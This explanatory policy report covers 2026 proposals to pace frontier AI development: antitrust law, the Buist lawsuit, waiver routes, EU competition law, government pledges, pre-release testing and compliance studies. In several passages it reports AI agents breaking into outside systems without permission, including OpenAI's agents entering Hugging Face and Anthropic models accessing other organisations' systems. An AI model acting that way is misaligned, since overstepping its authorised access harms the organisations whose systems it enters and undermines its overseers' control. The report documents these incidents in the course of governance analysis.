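In November, Amodei put more weight on legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

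### Support for the aim and agreement on terms

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. He had been moving in this direction since the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios. But he did not accept all of Amodei's terms. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

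Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", but his post did not commit the company to anything. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that Demis Hassabis's Google DeepMind had already been working with OpenAI and Anthropic for several weeks. This shows that three of the main rivals were talking, but not that they had agreed on any limit.

Meta's position matters because it could gain customers if other developers slowed down. The chief scientist of its AI division signed the July employee statement, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would still have to commit the company to specific terms before its rivals could count on it.

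The strongest opposition came from people close to the US government. In August David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the idea of a federal AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). He was objecting to regulation a month before Amodei's essay, so his argument applies most directly to the parts of the plan that need a government agency. A private agreement would avoid the queues but would not resolve his objection about China.

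ABC News listed competition, the profit motive and pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Amodei says the White House's later accord on advanced AI nevertheless advocated steps similar to one part of the plan, embedded evaluators.

By the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had endorsed the aim, and two of them had promised to admit evaluators. None had publicly agreed with the others on how much to slow down, what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide when it ended.

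### What American competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, "per se", without considering any justification.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could fall into the per se category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk who favours safety coordination, thinks the legal risk depends heavily on how companies design the agreement.

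His example is a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
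|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, since one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies formally agree with one another to pause | High, with a danger of per se condemnation |

Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also increase the antitrust risk by helping a prosecutor or plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. OpenAI could lawfully pause its own training after the Hugging Face incident, but promising to pause whenever Anthropic did could violate antitrust law.

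A safety argument might not protect companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous for the profession.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did not treat limits on televised college football as automatically illegal, because sports teams cannot hold a competition without agreeing on some rules. It weighed the limits and still struck them down. AI developers would find it hard to defend a pause with this reasoning, since each can build models without the others' agreement. They might have more success defending a common safety test. Felstead suggests that a court could also treat AI differently because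 its risks may be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not customers of any developer.

The US government has sued over an agreement to slow down a technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. Many people want frontier AI delayed, whereas the public wanted pollution controls sooner. But after *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a judge might still refuse to let companies decide which kind of progress the public is better off without.

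A company that breaks the Sherman Act can face criminal fines, and customers can sue it for three times their losses. State attorneys general can bring cases even if the federal government decides not to. Felstead therefore expects companies' lawyers to advise against some agreements that courts would eventually uphold.

Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, companies have generally been able to lobby together for a law without breaking the Sherman Act, even if the law would reduce competition. Rival developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to limit training runs, but they risk breaking antitrust law if they start applying the limit among themselves before Congress has acted.

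### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs, whom Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes as AI users in Florida and California, say the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They claim this would make paid subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They want triple damages, an order to stop the conduct and a jury trial, and they hope to represent other subscribers.

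*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

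The plaintiffs rely heavily on Amodei's request for a waiver. He wrote that certain conversations would need one. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the companies had already been working together. The complaint cites Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew their conduct amounted to coordination, and their decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. This argument could discourage other companies from asking regulators for permission, which would be unfortunate if the aim is to keep safety talks lawful.

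The case has weaknesses. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a conspiracy claim, because they may have reached the same decision separately. Musk's three words are poor evidence that SpaceXAI agreed to do anything. Lehane's confirmation of joint work is stronger evidence of contact, but companies can work together on safety tests without limiting how quickly they improve their products.

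The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers lost something. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up by October, which makes it hard to argue that a slowdown had already begun. The plaintiffs might have a better chance with their request for an order against future coordination, although a court would still want evidence of a real agreement.

The allegations remain unproven. Defendants in such cases usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before they have to hand over any documents. If the judge refused, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' emails, meeting notes and release plans. That prospect alone might make executives more careful about what they discuss.

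### Legal routes to an agreement

Companies that wanted to coordinate more safely could look for permission in several places.

| Route | Who has to act | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | None |
| New guidelines | Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | None directly, though courts may take note |
| Statutory waiver | Congress | Whatever the law provides |
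| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | President and attorney general | A defence for conduct within the agreement |
| Limits set by law | Congress | Strong, because companies are obeying a rule |

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described to it. The process usually takes months, but in 2020 the department promised answers within a week for projects related to Covid-19. That July it told a group of drug companies that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. AI developers could fairly easily ask for a letter about shared safety tests. A letter about a joint pause would be harder to get, and even with one, subscribers or a state attorney general could sue.

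Guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into such collaboration. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that new guidance place good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In a comment on the inquiry, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, agreed that collaboration on AI can help competition. But the centre would ask whether an arrangement restricts output or suppresses innovation, and an agreement to slow AI development might do both.

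Guidelines also depend on who is in office. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation of Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to follow stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. It dropped the investigation a few months later. AI developers that reached a safety agreement with a state government might be investigated too.

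Congress could pass a waiver, as it did in a similar way for joint research ventures in 1984. Under that law, courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in advance are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to bodies that develop technical standards in 2004. The law could help developers that wanted to do safety research together, but it was not written to let companies delay one another's products. A new law could cover specific safety discussions and require a government official to attend them. It could also expire after a few years.

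A less familiar option is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that helps national defence. It is separate from the powers in the act that the government considered using against Anthropic. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including those under state law. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and the government must keep a full record of the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

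Unlike most of the Act, section 708 has no expiry date. A president could therefore use it without waiting for Congress, which makes it the quickest route to real protection from private lawsuits. An agreement to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks would fit the section better than a general limit on AI progress, which is harder to describe as defence. But using section 708 requires a willing president, and Trump has so far resisted a coordinated slowdown.

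Felstead considers a statutory limit the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop work when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, they would not need an agreement with their rivals to do so. The law would also bind Meta and any newcomer that refused to join a private agreement. In June, Felstead thought such a law was the least likely option in the near term, and Sacks's objections would apply to it in full. Amodei's November proposals suggest that at least one developer now prefers legislation for the strictest limits.

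### The position in the European Union

Permission from the US government would not protect companies from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". It applies to foreign companies if their agreement affects the European market, as one between the leading AI developers almost certainly would.

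The European Commission used to grant exemptions for individual agreements, but it stopped in 2004. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies for the treaty's general exception. They must be able to show that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A safety agreement might meet these conditions if it produced more reliable models, but it would be hard to show that an agreement that only limited the rate of progress met the first condition.

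Constantin points out that the Commission has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability. She concludes that Europe has no waiver to grant. But the Commission has some discretion, because it can write informal letters about new legal questions. In 2020 it sent one to a group of medicine manufacturers so they could prevent shortages of hospital drugs. However, such letters do not bind national courts.

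AI developers that agree to slow down could face fines like those the European Commission imposed on carmakers in 2021. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The Commission accepted that carmakers may cooperate on technology but objected to their holding it back. AI developers would say that they were slowing down to protect the public, whereas the carmakers had denied people cleaner air. But they would have to make that argument under an EU treaty that does not explicitly mention AI safety.

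### The arguments over a waiver

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They also propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better political leadership, so they object to the exemption more than to the talks.

Suspicion of these agreements is reasonable, because rivals that meet to discuss how fast to improve their models could easily move on to prices, researchers' pay or how to keep out smaller competitors. A slowdown also tends to protect whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently ahead, and that it was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He grants that Amodei may be sincere and agrees that unrestrained competition is likely to end badly,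 but he thinks the industry should not police itself.

Altman's response weakens the case for a broad waiver. If existing law already allows OpenAI to let evaluators in, test its models and discuss safety with rivals, it does not need an exemption to do so.

Supporters of a waiver can reply that existing law, even with new guidance, would leave the most valuable kind of agreement open to antitrust suits. Developers cannot credibly promise to slow down together if any subscriber can sue them for doing it, and the *Buist* case shows that subscribers will. A waiver might also come sooner than detailed legislation on frontier AI, because Congress would not have to work out the technical limits itself. The talks a waiver permitted could help develop the standards that a later law would need. Felstead rejects a general exemption but supports a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies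 from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

The two sides are partly arguing about different activities. Companies probably need only clear guidance to share safety research or agree on a test for dangerous capabilities. But a binding limit on how fast they improve their models needs legal authority, and it seems better for a government to set that limit than for the companies to choose it in private. The government could still take their advice. Government limits would answer Karpf's question about who should decide and solve the problem of companies that stay out.

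If Congress will not pass such a law, a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act looks like a better substitute than a simple waiver, because officials would have to approve the terms and keep a record of the meetings. The waiver Amodei described would let the companies talk without either requirement.

### What developers already share

AI developers have had a channel for some safety information since before Amodei's essay. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

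- vulnerabilities, such as a newly discovered way to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as an attempt to misuse or break into a frontier AI system
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help someone cause harm on a large scale

A developer that discovers a trick for getting weapons instructions out of its model can warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. Such warnings carry a fairly low antitrust risk because they help each company improve its product and don't require any company to delay one. Governments have encouraged similar exchanges about computer security for years. In 2014 the two American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

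Neither Musk's company nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum when its members signed the agreement. The agreement is also voluntary, so it depends on companies being willing to tell competitors about their own failures.

A pacing agreement would need different information, such as how much compute each company was using, how quickly its models were improving and when it planned to release them. Competitors should not normally exchange such details, because they could use them to divide up the market. Instead, each company could show its records to the same evaluator, perhaps one already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and the evaluator would tell the others only whether that company had stayed within the limit. Felstead's analysis suggests that this would be easier to defend than a direct exchange, but the companies would still need a lawful basis for the limit if they had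 chosen it together.

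## Pledges that companies sign with governments

AI developers can make pledges to a government even when they cannot safely promise their rivals to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have each signed at least four pledges to governments since 2023, and Google and Meta have each signed at least three.

### How a pledge works

Officials usually draft a text and negotiate it with the companies, whose executives then sign or endorse it at a public event. A company that dislikes a sentence can refuse to sign, so the text can be no stricter than the least willing company would accept, unless the government is prepared to go ahead without that company.

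After signing, each company mostly checks its own compliance. Journalists and researchers can compare the pledge with what the company publishes, and a company that breaks its pledge may face bad publicity, hostile questions from legislators and perhaps a new law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that mislead consumers, and it has brought many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could try the same with a safety pledge, but the pledge would have to be specific enough for the agency to show that the company had broken it.

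| Pledge | Companies that signed | Main promises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 7, later 16 | Outside testing, protection of model weights, marking of AI-generated content | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16, later 20 | A published safety framework with limits on risk | Mainly the companies |
| White House accord (September 2026) | 6 | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company hires |
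| Paris Call (November 2026) | 10 at first | Disclosure of risks, outside evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | National authorities and independent evaluators |

None of the four sets a penalty.

### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

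Three months after the first signing, President Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that made developers report on their training and safety tests. The order turned a small part of the pledge into a legal duty, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2023 commitments still stand by their own terms because no federal regulation has replaced them, but no official seems to be responsible for them. Inflection is barely a frontier developer now because most of its staff moved to Microsoft in 2024.

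Companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to define how much risk from a model would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the closest that a large group of AI developers has come to signing a limit, although each company chose its own. Twelve of the 20 signers had published a framework by late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments, which seems to conflict with the Seoul promise because that promise did not depend on what rivals did.

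A company accused of breaking its pledge may face few consequences. For example, Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and the dispute seems to have ended there.

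### The White House accord

President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, along with Musk for SpaceXAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

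The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
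2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The last three layers check the first, but the accord sets no standard that the controls must meet. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's weak controls were working as the company intended. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see them.

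The clause about hacking responds to a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee that hears directly from safety staff is a sensible response if its members are independent in practice, but at Google and Meta the founders hold most of the votes and can replace directors who oppose them.

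The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies understood they had to police themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to. The accord probably changes little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already agreed to let in outside evaluators, but it may matter more at companies that had not.

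A foreign government could not rely on the accord as it could on a treaty, because the companies could legally drop their promises and the president would have no duty to stop them. The accord also lacks the signatures of Microsoft and Amazon, which run a large share of the data centres that other developers rent. Nvidia signed it, but none of its four layers covers making or selling chips.

Mascellino reports that the signers also promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety practices. Four of the six signers are the defendants in *Buist v. Anthropic*, and the president's signature does not protect them from antitrust claims over what they discuss at those meetings.

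Opinions of the accord differed, even among people who had helped bring it about. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks, the president's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should rely so much on self-policing. His colleague Shri Narayanan, an engineer, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation against the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

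### Who oversees the accord

At the signing, Trump suggested that he would name a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement, and that he would pick its leader after consulting the industry. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor.

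Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. It can ask companies for information but cannot order them to provide it. But its members have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson has chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat a broken promise as deception.

The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models.

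The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed to at a meeting with the force. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
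| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The dates make the accord much easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has named an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and companies promise only to "aim" for the board meeting. The committee might meet a month after the auditor starts, on the day the company's own standards are due, when there would be little compliance to review.

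### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many of them by video, including Altman and Amodei. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, and four civil society organisations.

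The declaration stayed open to new signatures. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text does not.

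The verbs show how firmly each point binds the signers. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment goes further than most pledges because it covers unreleased models.

Developers also commit to outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. That wording would let a company keep doing whatever it does now. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. All the signers "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious incidents to one another and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

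Governments, for their part, committed to offer secure channels through which employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation, and they recognised a need to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage. The White House accord has no equivalent to either.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent joined the discussions. Nvidia and SpaceXAI are also missing from the published lists. The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French group CeSIA said it was too weak.

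The absence of the United States is a particular problem because all signers commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the most important such authority is the American government, which has no mandatory general safety standard for frontier models. Their promise requires more of them in Europe, where the EU's AI Act already binds companies that sell general-purpose models.

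### Testing models before release

Government testing is the closest these arrangements come to inspection. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies that autumn. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The agreements are voluntary, and the centre cannot stop the release of a model that fails a test.

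In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government early access to their models. An earlier draft had proposed a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut this to 30 days, which Politico described as a victory for the industry. The administration said it wanted to improve cyber defences, because new models had become much better at finding flaws in software.

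Officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies accepted it. The government has not published it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together how it works from press reports and people familiar with the process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, using tests that may be classified. A covered model has closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework apparently defines neither of the last two terms clearly.
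2. The developer may hand over the model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the final product.
3. A group of officials from across the administration reviews it in a secure environment that logs all access. The company's own employees would have limited access during that time.
4. Selected "trusted partners" can use the most powerful models early. The list of partners is secret.

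Limiting employees' access to new models could be valuable, because developers often use a model internally for some time before selling it. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a review of a nearly finished model comes too late to affect its training, which a limit on compute would restrict.

Smaller developers complain that a handful of large companies were present when officials explained the rules. They worry that customers will prefer models with the government's approval, and those that publish their weights do not know whether they could get it. Excluding open-weight models also spares companies that are trying to catch up from a possible month's delay. It leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them anyway.

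People with very different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He has a point that it may not be entirely voluntary. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, and a company might hesitate to refuse a review after that.

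The framework's secrecy is a serious weakness for an arms-control-style agreement, because a foreign government could not tell which American models officials had tested, what standard they had used or what the results were.

In December, Microsoft asked for a compulsory version of these pledges. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release, and says countries should discuss whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. Such a rule would probably apply first to developers whose models are more advanced than Microsoft's, so the proposal may burden Microsoft less than them. Microsoft also owns a large stake in one of those developers, OpenAI.

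### Scoring companies on their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure compliance. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring guide and scored each of the 16 companies on public evidence that it had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

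The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

17% × 16 ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

The low scores mostly show that outsiders could not tell whether the companies had kept their promise to protect their model weights. The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail, so one that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

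In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified which capabilities would make it pause development. The researchers work with SaferAI, a French nonprofit whose director later signed the Paris Call.

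These scores measure the quality of a company's written framework, which may not match how carefully the company behaves. The companies that signed in Seoul had not promised to meet those 65 criteria. But they had promised to define intolerable risk, and a framework that doesn't specify when the company would stop does little to fulfill that promise.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. In the summer 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded seven developers using 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and none got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI more capable than people. The index covers many practices that companies never promised to adopt, and its grades depend on the judgement of a small panel.

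| Study | What it scored | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | 16 | Average just over 50%, highest 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | 12 | 8% to 35% |
| *AI Safety Index*, summer 2025 | Safety practices in general | 7 | F to C+ |

None of the three studies compares signers with similar companies that did not sign, or with the same companies before they signed. OpenAI may have scored 83% because of its pledge, or because it was already doing most of what the White House asked. The accord of September 2026 would allow a better test, at least for simple steps such as hiring an auditor. Researchers can record what each company was doing before the first deadline and compare the signers with Microsoft and Amazon.

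### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

The accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Supporters of pledges expect companies to work out what is practical and lawmakers to then copy it into law.

The safety frameworks that AI companies promised in Seoul are the best example of a voluntary pledge becoming a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework much like the ones they had promised. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California implements the law will have consequences for the rest of the country and abroad. The EU also tied a voluntary pledge to binding law, since companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for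 general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Some developers that signed pledges have also asked for legislation. A company that already bears the cost of a safety practice has a reason to want its rivals to bear it too. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same week as the June executive order. The blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

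Critics see the pledges as a substitute for law, and the federal record partly supports them. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The accord also followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Pressure for legislation was presumably high at the time, and the administration could cite the accord as a response. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between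 developers would reduce the risks.

Looking at which government acted helps reconcile the two views. The White House collected pledges in 2023 and 2026, and the one binding order that followed the first set lasted 15 months. The lasting laws came from California and the EU, which had less reason to treat a promise to the White House as their own achievement. This suggests the pledges did not prevent legislation elsewhere, though nobody can know whether Congress would have acted sooner without them. Congress did have bipartisan proposals to consider, including a draft of the Great American AI Act by June 2026 and, by August, the FRONTIER Act, which would put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI.

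A pledge is easier to turn into law if it promises something definite, such as a published framework or an annual audit. To require "robust internal controls", a legislature would have to decide what the phrase means. A law may also copy a pledge's weaknesses. Senate Bill 53 makes developers follow their own frameworks but, like the Seoul commitments, lets them choose most of the thresholds. The companies that signed those commitments in 2024 therefore helped to decide which choices the law would leave to them.

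## Company executives and talks between the United States, China and the UN

Neither American pledges and laws nor Chinese rules can limit developers in the other country, so common limits would have to come from talks between the two governments. They began discussing AI regularly in 2026. Company executives tried to influence these talks, but they had no vote and were not parties to anything the governments agreed.

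### Roles for executives

The UN Security Council can invite anyone it considers competent to give it information. It invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to brief it in 2023. Invited speakers can make proposals, but only the 15 member states vote.

Some governments have since given executives more access to their leaders. In June 2026, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call this step unprecedented in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In July, Clark, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including several heads of state. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline, so it is unlikely to negotiate limits on AI.

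Company staff can also join a national delegation, where they have to follow their government's position. American delegations to the conferences that revise the radio treaty include company engineers on these terms. Executives who travel with a president may also pursue deals for their own companies. In November 2017 the chief executive of Qualcomm, a chip designer, went to Beijing with President Trump's trade delegation, and the company signed non-binding deals worth $12 billion with three Chinese phone makers.

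### Unofficial talks

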